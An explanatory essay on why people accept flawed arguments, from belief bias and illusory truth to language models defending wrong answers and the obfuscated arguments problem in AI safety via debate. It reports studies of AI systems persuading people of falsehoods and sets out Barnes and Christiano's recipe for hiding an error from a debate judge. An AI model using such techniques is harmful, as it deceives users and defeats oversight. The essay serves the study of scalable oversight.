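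Guan and Valiant warn that a mismatched video isn't a strict counterpart of an adversarial example. It is not a tiny change to a normal video, and relying on a speaker's lips is usually sensible. The attack also made people mishear, but it didn't make them hear a sentence the attacker had chosen. A second experiment was closer to a search for adversarial examples. In 2018 a recording of the word "Laurel" became famous because about half of listeners heard "Yanny". Guan and Valiant screened 5,000 synthesised words for a similar balance of frequencies, listened to the best 50, and tested five on 15 people. All five divided the listeners. One slowed clip of "worlds" sounded like "worlds" to five people, like "yikes" or something close to it to four, and like "nights" or "lights" to six.

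Attacks on speech-recognition software show how differently people and machines can respond to the same recording. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues altered recordings in ways people effectively could not hear, making software transcribe any sentence the researchers chose. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), researchers played each of six recordings with hidden phrases to 25 people. The software recognised the phrases every time. For five of the recordings, one or two people picked the right phrase from a list of eight, fewer than the roughly three expected from guessing.

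### Guessing a machine's mistake

People can often work out how a machine will misread a picture, which might suggest that they share its weaknesses. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 strange patterns that a network had classified as familiar objects. Given the network's label and a random one, people picked the network's 74% of the time. Another group chose from all 48 labels to say what each pattern looked like. They agreed with the network more often than chance on 81% of the patterns, but that is a low bar, since random guesses would match about 2% of the time.

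The researchers also used handwritten digits that an attack had made a network misread. They asked people to guess which digit, other than the original, the network had output, and 89% of participants did better than chance. But the participants could still read the original digit, so correctly guessing that the network took a 4 for a 7 doesn't mean they mistook it for a 7 themselves.

The experiments suggest that some machine errors depend on patterns people can see. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) supports this by reporting recognisable features in the changes that ordinary attacks make. The extent of this overlap between human and machine perception is disputed. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers found that agreement with the machine's labels varied widely between people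 and between images. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, and it fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and labels.

### From perception to reasoning

A correction for guessing makes it easier to compare a slight bias with a change in what people see. Let $q$ be the share of answers that match the attacker's target and $g$ the share that would match by guessing. If people guess whenever the attack fails, the share of answers that the attack decides is

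$$s = \frac{q-g}{1-g}$$

For the smallest changes in the omelette-style experiment, $s$ is about 4%, compared with 71% for the network that judged the same kind of pairs. For the targeted changes of Gaziv and colleagues, it is about 55%. A 4% bias could matter to someone who alters pictures that millions of people see, but it gives little control over what any one person believes.

These figures don't measure how sure people were. There are hints that misleading inputs often leave people less sure, whereas classifiers can make mistakes with high confidence. With Elsayed's pictures, people tended to answer more slowly when the attack competed with the correct label. Guan and Valiant's listeners reported an average uncertainty of 42.9% on sentences they got right despite the altered video, compared with 19.4% with the original.

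The 70-millisecond results are weak evidence about how a careful reader would respond to an argument, because that reader can go back over it and check it. The closest parallel to the unlimited-viewing results is the case of a reader who has to choose between two answers with no real evidence for either. A well-turned phrase might influence that choice even if it couldn't change the reader's mind about something they can plainly see is true.

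A test can miss weaknesses in human perception if it searches for them with an unsuitable model. Searches using ordinary neural networks found almost no image changes that affected people's answers, while searches using robust networks found changes of the same size that altered 90% of answers. Irving and Askell recognised that tests using arguments could miss weaknesses in the same way. But vision researchers improved their search by using networks that already predicted parts of human vision well, and an attacker would need a comparably good model of how people judge arguments.

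## Cues that make a flawed argument feel sound

Over decades of research, psychologists have found several features that lead people to accept a bad step in an argument, including a conclusion they already believe, a claim they have seen before, and technical detail that adds nothing. In the terms Ilyas and colleagues use for image classifiers, most of these features are useful but not robust.

### A conclusion the reader already believes

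Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students short passages with two premises each and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. One invalid argument was roughly: no addictive things are cheap; some cigarettes are cheap; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises would still hold if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things. When the researchers swapped the categories, the same form of argument led to the conclusion that some cigarettes are not addictive, which people found much harder to believe.

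The table shows how often students accepted each kind of argument.

| Experiment | Students | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, validity made no difference when the conclusion was believable. In the second, some students saw the premises without the surrounding prose, and in the third, everyone was told to say yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically. The bias persisted despite both changes. *Debiasing by instruction* describes a later experiment in which the bias also persisted despite instructions that stressed logical necessity, although an earlier experiment had suggested that such instructions help.

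Evans and colleagues considered two main explanations. People may accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree, or they may confuse a conclusion that could be true with one that must be. The students' accounts give some support to the first explanation. Of the 22 who accepted the invalid but believable argument in the first experiment, only six mentioned both premises in explaining why, and 14 brought in irrelevant information.

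These acceptance rates seem to show that people reason worse when they like the conclusion. In the second experiment, validity changed acceptance by 20 percentage points for believable conclusions and by 49 for unbelievable ones. But differences between percentages can mislead. Signal detection theory, which *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* outlines, separates sensitivity (how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones) from response bias (how strong an argument has to seem before they say yes). In the simplest version of the theory, if people accept a share $H$ of valid arguments and a share $F$ of invalid ones, their sensitivity is

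$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Imagine a reader with a sensitivity of exactly 1 who is lenient towards believable conclusions and strict towards unbelievable ones. This reader might accept 93% of valid and 69% of invalid arguments when the conclusion is believable, and 58% and 21% when it isn't. The gap grows from 24 points to 37, although the reader's ability to spot a bad argument hasn't changed.

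In 2010 Dube and colleagues argued that belief affects only response bias, which contradicted most theories of the effect. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, combined 22 studies in which a total of 993 people had rated their confidence as well as answering. Believability made no general difference to sensitivity across the studies, but it did seem to matter for some people, depending on their reasoning ability. Applying the formula above to the averages from the second experiment by Evans's group still gives a sensitivity of about 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones, but Trippas and colleagues warn that averaging over different people can distort such figures. *When fast logic meets slow belief* raises the possibility that the bias itself comes from averaging people who judge by logic with people who judge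 by belief.

The dispute over whether the problem is only response bias matters less to an attacker than to psychologists, because readers who demand less of an argument when its conclusion sounds likely will accept more bad arguments either way. The dispute matters more for the remedy. If the problem is only response bias, readers can protect themselves by becoming stricter, but they will then reject more sound arguments too.

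Belief bias also hinders the many attackers who argue for falsehoods that sound false. *Necessity, possibility and belief* compared believable and unbelievable conclusions with neutral ones, and reports that people were markedly more likely to reject the unbelievable ones and somewhat more likely to accept the believable ones. An attacker might get round this by splitting the argument into stages and putting the bad step where it leads to a false intermediate claim that sounds likely.

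### Repetition and ease of reading

People tend to believe a statement more if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The average rating of statements that appeared every time rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of statements that appeared only once barely changed. Repetition had the same effect on true and false statements.

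Repeating a statement makes it seem truer. The usual explanation is fluency, or ease of processing. A familiar sentence is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Knowing the facts doesn't fully prevent this. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots. The added effect of each repetition shrinks quickly, however. Hassan and Barber (2021) repeated statements up to 27 times and found that the second exposure produced the largest gain.

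There is weaker evidence that fluency affects how carefully people reason. A well-known experiment from 2007 suggested that a hard-to-read font makes people think harder and so solve more trick questions. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. So an argument that reads smoothly may gain a little credibility, but there is little reason to think a harder-to-read font would help readers catch its error. Most studies of repetition have also used isolated facts, and readers may respond differently to a repeated step in an argument.

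### Technical detail that explains nothing

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, tested whether adding irrelevant neuroscience makes bad explanations seem better. They described psychological findings and gave each either a good explanation or a circular one that restated the finding. Some versions also included a phrase about brain scans or brain regions that didn't help explain the finding. On a scale from −3 to +3, people without neuroscience training rated the circular explanations about −0.7 on average without the phrase and about 0.2 with it. The phrase did little for good explanations, which people already liked. Such phrases also swayed students on a neuroscience course, but they didn't sway experts.

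Technical vocabulary probably persuades because it usually signals knowledge, and a reader who can't assess the detail has only that signal to go on. This effect has held up better than a related one from a 2008 experiment, which suggested that a brain image makes an article more convincing. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image*, ran ten further experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found that the image had little or no effect.

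The evidence is weaker for jargon. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a debate experiment in which adding jargon to an argument moved verdicts an estimated 7.2 percentage points towards the side using it, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

### False premises that readers overlook

Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know that Noah built the ark. Erickson and Mattson, who described this Moses illusion in 1981, found that it depends on the substitute resembling the original. Moses is also a bearded Old Testament figure, so he fits the question well enough, but people notice the error at once if the name is Nixon. Readers apparently check whether a word roughly fits its context instead of comparing every detail with what they know.

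When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many people answer "two" without noticing that it should be Noah. Song and Schwarz (2008) reported that 88% of people missed the error when the question was in a clear font and 53% when the font was hard to read. The font effect is uncertain because the experiment was small and a similar result with trick questions failed to replicate, but the basic illusion is much better established. An attacker can exploit it by putting a false detail in a part of the sentence the reader has no reason to examine. In this example, readers are thinking about the number of animals, not who built the ark. Readers who know the correct fact can still miss the error if they don't think to use what they know.

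### Insight and the illusion of understanding

The sudden "aha" feeling of having solved something usually accompanies correct solutions. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, tested whether it could also make an unrelated claim seem truer. They showed 300 people factual claims in which one word was scrambled into an anagram. People rated claims as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the claims were false. The effect was largest, at about 0.63 standard deviations, when they also reported an aha moment.

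Solving an anagram in a sentence is not evidence that the sentence is true, but it does make the sentence easier to understand, so part of the effect could be fluency. *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (2022), by the same group, reports a similar result for broad beliefs about life in a sample of 3,000 people. In a further experiment, the effect appeared only when the insight and the claim came at the same moment. To exploit this, an author would therefore have to let readers work out the false conclusion themselves, since a puzzle elsewhere in the text would not work.

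People also overestimate how well they understand explanations. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out how the devices work. Their ratings fell afterwards. The drop was much smaller for the plots of films and for procedures such as cooking a dish, so this isn't just general overconfidence. People can see the parts of a zip, and they seem to mistake that for knowing how the parts interact. Similarly, a reader can follow every sentence of an explanation without noticing that one sentence doesn't support the next.

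Writing out an explanation helps less than researchers once hoped. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who had to explain how a political policy would work became less extreme in their support or opposition. In three attempts to repeat the result, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) found that people again rated their own understanding lower after explaining, but their views did not become more moderate.

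### One argument, written twice

A short argument for a popular falsehood shows how an author could combine these cues. The plain version is:

> At any moment, most brain cells are silent. A silent cell is not in use. So most of the brain is never used.

The premises are roughly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow because different cells are silent at different times. An improved version keeps the same two premises and the same bad step:

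> Why do we never use most of our brains? Functional imaging tracks the flow of oxygenated blood through the cortex. At any moment, most neurons are silent, like the dark rooms of a house with one lamp on. A silent neuron is not in use. Most of us have felt that we could do more than we do. When you put the pieces together, you will see why: most of the brain is never used.

| Change | Cue it adds |
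|---|---|
| An opening question that presupposes the conclusion | Overlooked false premise |
| The same claim at the start and at the end | Repetition |
| The sentence about imaging, and "neurons" for "brain cells" | Irrelevant technical detail and jargon |
| The comparison with a dark house | Illusion of understanding |
| The remark that most of us could do more | Belief in the conclusion |
| "Put the pieces together" | Feeling of insight |

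None of the additions supports the conclusion. The comparison with a house even exposes the error to anyone who thinks it through, since someone may switch on a lamp in another room an hour later. Some of the cues are probably weak in this form. For example, Laukkonen's participants solved a real puzzle, whereas this reader is only invited to feel clever. The experiments also don't show whether six small cues add up, as pixel changes do in a linear classifier, or whether noticing one makes a reader suspicious of the rest. The second version is also longer, and length alone can hide an error.

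### Language models that defend wrong answers

When asked, a language model can write an explanation that makes a wrong answer look right. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues called this adversarial helpfulness. For 500 common-sense questions, they told three models to convince an audience that the second-best answer was definitely correct. People rated how convincing each wrong answer was, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 for GPT-4, from 3.66 to 3.72 for Claude and from 3.74 to 3.84 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

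These are weak measurements. The ratings before any explanation should have been about the same for all three models, since the wrong answers appear to have been the same. Yet they differed by 0.78, more than even GPT-4's explanations added. Some of the questions also had no clearly right answer. One asked what the government sometimes has too much of, and the model had to defend "trouble".

Ajwani and colleagues used a separate model to look for ten persuasion strategies in explanations written by three language models. On the common-sense questions, 90% of GPT-4's explanations played up the advantages of the wrong answer over the alternatives and 79% presented evidence selectively, while only 5% appealed to authority. When the task was to judge how two sentences were logically related, more than 90% of all three models' explanations reframed the question. Presenting evidence selectively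 doesn't require a false statement, so checking each sentence for accuracy would not catch it.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had a language model explain right and wrong answers to exam questions, varying the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Each of 205 people rated their trust in 40 answers, 30 of them wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. In about 65% of cases, people named the explanation as the reason for their rating. In those cases, wrong answers scored 4.53 and right answers 4.59, a difference that chance could easily produce. When people relied on what they already knew, right answers scored 5.76 and wrong ones 4.47.

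The explanations did not help these readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The experiment can't show that the explanations raised anyone's trust, because nobody rated an answer without one. People who cited the explanation may also have known the least about the question and failed to tell the answers apart for that reason.

Citations and statistics were the most reliable way to earn trust in most subjects. A neutral tone generally did better than flattery or sympathy. When explanations combined step-by-step reasoning, citations, a neutral tone and visual emphasis, wrong answers scored 0.91 points higher than right ones. That figure is probably too high, because the options allow for 126 combinations, with only about 49 ratings of wrong answers for each, and the highest of so many noisy averages is usually inflated by chance. Misleading explanations generally worked best when they read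 like an expert's, which fits the results on technical detail.

### How much an explanation adds to a wrong answer

People sometimes accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it, so measuring an argument's effect requires comparing it with the bare answer. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. Their 1,192 participants rated news headlines or trivia from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) before and after reading an AI system's feedback. For false headlines, a "true" label alone raised belief by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation written by GPT-3 raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a "false" label alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

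People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no less affected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. But belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation, even if true, didn't logically support the system's verdict. There was no clear effect of this kind for true headlines.

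Danry and colleagues' title result, that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, needs careful interpretation because they measured how far people's ratings moved. Someone who already doubts a false headline can lower their rating only a little when an honest system agrees with them, but can raise it a lot when a deceptive one disagrees. The researchers also mislabeled at least one of the published trivia examples. They classed the statement that a plane's black box is black as true, and counted as deceptive an explanation that correctly described it as bright orange.

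An experiment with harder questions found a smaller effect on wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people with a high-school education problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which few of them could solve. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers from a language model and judged which were correct. Each condition had 25 people. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's accuracy figures.

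| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |
| The answer and the model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| The answer and a summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |

Palod and colleagues call one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative. Their figures are more favorable, since an argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by only 5. False trust, which they measure as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers in each condition, the 5-point increase could easily be chance, and even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments is uncertain. The wrong answers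 were also ordinary mistakes by the model, not ones chosen because they were easy to defend.

More persuasive wording does not always help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw the relevant facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, but did not measurably change the accuracy of their decisions. People saw the correct answer after every decision, so they could learn how far to trust the predictions.

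Conversations have the largest effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. In their third experiment, with 420 students, they selected the correct answer each student was most confident in, at 95% on average. Each student then either had a conversation of up to five minutes with GPT-4.5, which argued for the wrong answer, or saw a single line saying the wrong answer was correct. The conversation changed 42% of students' answers, compared with 17% for the single line.

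The 25-point difference is good evidence that argument can be much more persuasive than assertion, even against a belief that people hold confidently. But the choice of questions favoured argument, because the researchers had picked ones that people often get wrong. In a trial run, the average accuracy was 47%, about what guessing would give. Some students who were confidently right may have had poor reasons for their answers, and so had little to say when GPT-4.5 offered reasons that sounded better.

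Having some knowledge of the question helped students tell good arguments from bad. In the first two experiments, the opening conversation was about a question the student felt sure of. When GPT-4.5 disagreed with the student, it won 84% of these conversations if it argued for the truth and 57% if it didn't. On questions the student was least sure of, arguing for the truth gave it no clear advantage. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success, but flattering explanations did poorly in the experiment by Fan and colleagues. This may be because compliments work better in a conversation, where the speaker can tie them to what the person has just said.

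Experience with the assistant protected students only if they could find out that it had been wrong. In the third experiment, some students first had four conversations in which the assistant defended a wrong answer. In the fifth conversation, 21% of those who had learned the correct answer after each earlier one still gave up their own correct answer, compared with 48% of those who had not learned it. The assistant, GPT-4.5, used a single set of instructions, and nobody had selected its best replies from a larger number of attempts.

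## How length and structure hide an error

A reader who ignores polish, jargon and the appeal of a conclusion could still accept a bad argument, because sometimes no single step looks wrong. The argument may fail because it has too many steps, a word changes meaning between them, the author never mentions a possibility, or the part that takes longest to check contains an error.

### Small doubts that multiply

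Suppose an argument needs twenty steps to be true, and each is 95% likely. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

A reader who judges a twenty-step argument one step at a time will probably accept all twenty and finish nearly certain of the conclusion. Multiplying the steps' probabilities helps only if the reader estimates them very accurately. Someone who rates each step at 99% instead of 95% gets 82% for the whole argument. For the whole argument to be 95% likely, each step would have to be about 99.7% likely, and hardly anyone can tell 99.7% from 95% by reading a sentence.

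The 36% is the chance that the argument works, not the chance that its conclusion is true, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The calculation also doesn't apply when an author offers twenty separate reasons, any one of which would be enough.

Independence means that learning that some steps are true tells the reader nothing about the others. Without it, each factor has to be the probability of a step given all the earlier ones:

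$$P(S_1,\dots,S_n) = P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1)\cdots P(S_n \mid S_1,\dots,S_{n-1})$$

This can change the result enormously. In every row of this table, each step is still 95% likely when taken alone.

| How the twenty steps are related | Chance that all of them are true |
|---|---|
| Exactly one is false, and it could equally be any of them | 0% |
| They are independent | 36% |
| About half of each step's risk comes from one shared source | 58% |
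| All of the risk comes from one shared source | 95% |

If all twenty steps rely on a shared source, such as a database, an error in it would make them fail together, so the argument is more likely to hold than multiplying the steps' probabilities suggests. But steps can also be related in a way that guarantees a failure. *Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano on AI safety experiments, gives a two-step example. Someone knows that claims A and B can't both be true, but not which is false. Each seems 50% likely, so multiplying gives a 25% chance that both are true, although the correct chance is zero.

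### Shifting terms and missing alternatives

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate, a procedure in which two advocates argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The advocates were people, and the questions were physics puzzles. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a puzzle about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest advocate argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills over.

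"The iceberg" can mean the ice and air together, or only the ice. The ice alone does displace more water than before, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. The tub would overflow if the ice and air together displaced more water, but they don't. A judge who checks the two steps separately can therefore find a reading that makes each one true. The honest advocate could point out the switch in meaning, but the explanation exceeded the word limit and didn't work reliably.

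An argument by elimination can fail even if every word keeps its meaning. Suppose an engineer says that a server failed because of its hardware, its software or an attack, then correctly rules out hardware and an attack. If the power might have gone off, the engineer still can't conclude that the software failed. Barnes and colleagues saw something similar in their debates, where dishonest advocates often broke a problem down wrongly and then made true claims within that breakdown.

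Language models also skip alternatives when they solve science problems. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., 2026) studied solutions that reach the correct answer without a valid derivation. In chemistry, 60% of these solutions proposed a plausible answer and checked that it fitted the given facts, but never ruled out other answers. Others silently dropped one of the problem's conditions. An automatic judge developed using experts' labels caught only 61% of the solutions that experts had confirmed were invalid, and 44% of those in chemistry.

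### Errors that are expensive to check

An argument needs less checking when its conclusion can be false only if many of its parts are wrong. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine a claim that people should believe if most of 99 research papers support it. Suppose an advocate says that 66 do. If most don't, then at most 49 do, so the advocate is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Someone who checks ten of the 66 at random has about a 96% chance of finding one that doesn't support the claim.

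Suppose the advocate says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. Being wrong about one of those 50 would overturn the majority, and checking ten of them at random has only a 20% chance of finding the error. A dishonest advocate therefore has a reason to prefer arguments that only just succeed.

The difference grows if the advocate defends each paper with another set of claims, and each of those with another. Li and colleagues prove that a procedure that can only ask the judge for verdicts needs on the order of $\rho^d$ verdicts to find a flawed claim. Here $d$ is the number of levels, and $\rho$ measures how sensitive each level is to errors under the best possible breakdown of the claim. Since $\rho$ is about 4 in the first example and 50 in the second, three levels require roughly 64 verdicts in the first and 125,000 in the second, ignoring constant factors.

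An advocate can also spread an error thinly. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, both sides know the total number of items in a large collection but can count only small parts of it exactly. The dishonest side overstates the total, splits the excess between the collection's two halves, and keeps splitting it within each half. Rough estimates can't reveal which half's figure is too high. If there are many more small parts than errors, the dishonest side's figure will be correct for almost any part that someone counts.

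Tests of AI systems that review research papers suggest that errors are more likely to be missed when checking them takes more work. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. With detailed instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found about 80% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, but only 18% of the errors about what a cited work had found. A system that had to fetch and read the cited works found 47% of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 27%.

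That advantage disappeared on the machine-learning papers, where several systems found 53–60% of the citation errors. The researchers think the models already knew that literature better. So a dishonest author is probably less likely to be caught giving a false description of an obscure source than a false sum, at least until sources become easy to look up.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

Barnes and Christiano found that an advocate can make a long argument in which one step must be false but any step could be the false one. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge number whose two prime factors are very hard to find. A dishonest advocate claims that it has no prime factors, because it has none below some number X and none above X. The opponent can prove that the number has factors, so one of these claims must be false. But the opponent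 can't tell which one without knowing something about where the factors are.

A judge would probably see through that case, since proving that the number has factors is clearly easier than finding them. The general method is harder to spot. Suppose the advocate wants to defend a false claim F:

1. The advocate picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and whose truth neither side knows. The argument is "A is true" and "A implies F". Since F is false, exactly one of these is false.
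2. The opponent can't tell which, so the advocate defends both. For "A is true", the advocate picks another uncertain statement, B, and argues that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. The advocate defends "A implies F" in the same way, using a statement C.
3. There are now four claims, and again exactly one is false. Which one depends on facts that neither side knows:

| If A is | and | then the only false claim is |
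|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | B implies A |
| false | B is false | If B implies A, then A is true |
| true | C is true | C implies that A implies F |
| true | C is false | If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F |

4. The advocate keeps splitting. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, one of them false. A judge with time to check 20 has about a 2% chance of reaching it.

Suppose an argument depends on 1,000 claims, exactly one of which is false, and a judge can't tell which. Each claim is then about 99.9% likely to be true. Even a judge who multiplies these probabilities gets about a 37% chance that the argument holds, when it is certain to fail, because multiplying them assumes the claims are independent.

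An advocate can hide an error in ordinary language, without symbolic logic. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the advocate chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, and substantial enough to support the answer. The advocate then defends that subclaim with another chosen the same way. After many rounds, the advocate either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make the wrong answer easy to support.

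An opponent who can't find the error in a long argument can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a long, correct argument, so the judge can't reject every argument that draws this complaint. Rejecting all long arguments doesn't work either, because honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics puzzles. Each already had around 30 claims when it was less than half complete, and judges would often have needed at least 99% confidence in a claim to side with the honest advocate.

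### What happened when people debated

The OpenAI team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In the early debates, the advocates wrote freely, and the procedure was unreliable even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on a question. Dishonest advocates ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or repeated the most appealing part of their case. In response, the team made stricter rules to keep both sides on one disputed claim at a time.

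Under the stricter rules, dishonest advocates could still escape by moving the debate to topics that confused everyone. In one debate, Barnes played both sides of a question about two pipes that squirt water. The honest side believed that, without friction, both pipes must squirt water equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that faster-moving fluid has lower pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. The honest side was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. The rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw, so the dishonest side didn't have to understand its own argument.

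Barnes and Christiano say they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. This is suggestive, but their evidence consists of worked examples and doesn't measure how often such arguments fool people. They had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said the team had not robustly shown the effect by experiment and had mostly judged by eye that someone with practice could produce such arguments. She also thought familiarity with a subject might help people notice them. A needlessly complicated argument about mechanics would look fishy to her, but she wouldn't know what a normal argument about quantum physics looks like.

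### How many planted errors careful readers find

Peer reviewers, the experts who check papers for scientific journals, are about as careful as readers usually get. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight errors into a paper, and no reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a much larger test with 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Each of three papers contained nine major errors, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each one. They found an average of between 2.58 and 3 major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one or none.

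Training reviewers doesn't seem to change this much. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, reviewed the evidence and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. However, a reviewer can miss errors without accepting a false conclusion. One who finds three serious mistakes may reject the paper without finding the other six.

Adding reviewers helps less if they all miss the same things. If each reviewer independently had a one in three chance of finding an error, three reviewers would all miss it about 30% of the time. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the misses were systematic. The best system found 71 errors on its own, and combining all the systems raised the total to 93.

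The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which a reader can notice only by knowing what should be there. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that it reported all of its measures, and no system raised the possibility that the researchers had left some out. People also struggle to notice omissions. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* describes a study in which reviewers of medical trials missed more omissions than they detected.

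Results for AI reviewers vary a lot with the system and the kind of error. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test on 115 papers, each with one planted error in its logic. The best system reported only 27% of these errors. It had noted some of the others while reading but left them out of its final review. Litvak didn't count false alarms, but Zubeldia and colleagues found that, for most of the systems they tested, fewer than 10% of the objections were wrong.

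Checking an explanation seems especially hard when its conclusion is right. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected arguments about whether computer programs worked, and asked expert programmers and language models from 2024 and 2025 to say what was wrong with the flawed ones. When an argument's conclusion was wrong, experts identified the problem 60% of the time and the best model 77%. When the conclusion was right but the reasoning was flawed, the figures fell to 26% and 40%. Ambiguity may explain some of that drop, since the experts often disagreed about what the problem was.

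The same collection includes wrong answers to medical questions that researchers had chosen for their difficulty. One clinician correctly described the error in 34% of these answers, compared with 80% for the best model. But nobody had searched through many versions of these answers for the ones readers were most likely to accept. Litvak came a little closer to such a search. Models easily found the errors in his first version, so he revised the set several times, mainly by deleting text, until it contained errors they would miss.

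### Proofs that a computer checks

Proof assistants such as Lean make these tricks useless in mathematics and some software. An author writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language. A small program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step is invalid.

Doubts don't accumulate in a machine-checked proof, because the program never accepts a step as merely likely. A proof with a million steps is therefore about as trustworthy as one with ten. A term can't change meaning, because its definition is fixed. If the author splits a problem into cases and forgets one, the program rejects the proof as incomplete. The author also can't hide a mistake in a part that is too laborious to check, because the program checks every step, and confident writing doesn't affect the result.

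An obfuscated argument fails for the same reason. The opponent doesn't have to find the false claim among 1,024, because the advocate has to prove all of them, and the false one has no proof as long as the axioms are consistent. Barnes and colleagues were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics, so they tested it on fuzzier questions. But proving every claim means writing out the whole argument, and the original hope for debate was to settle questions whose full arguments are too long for that.

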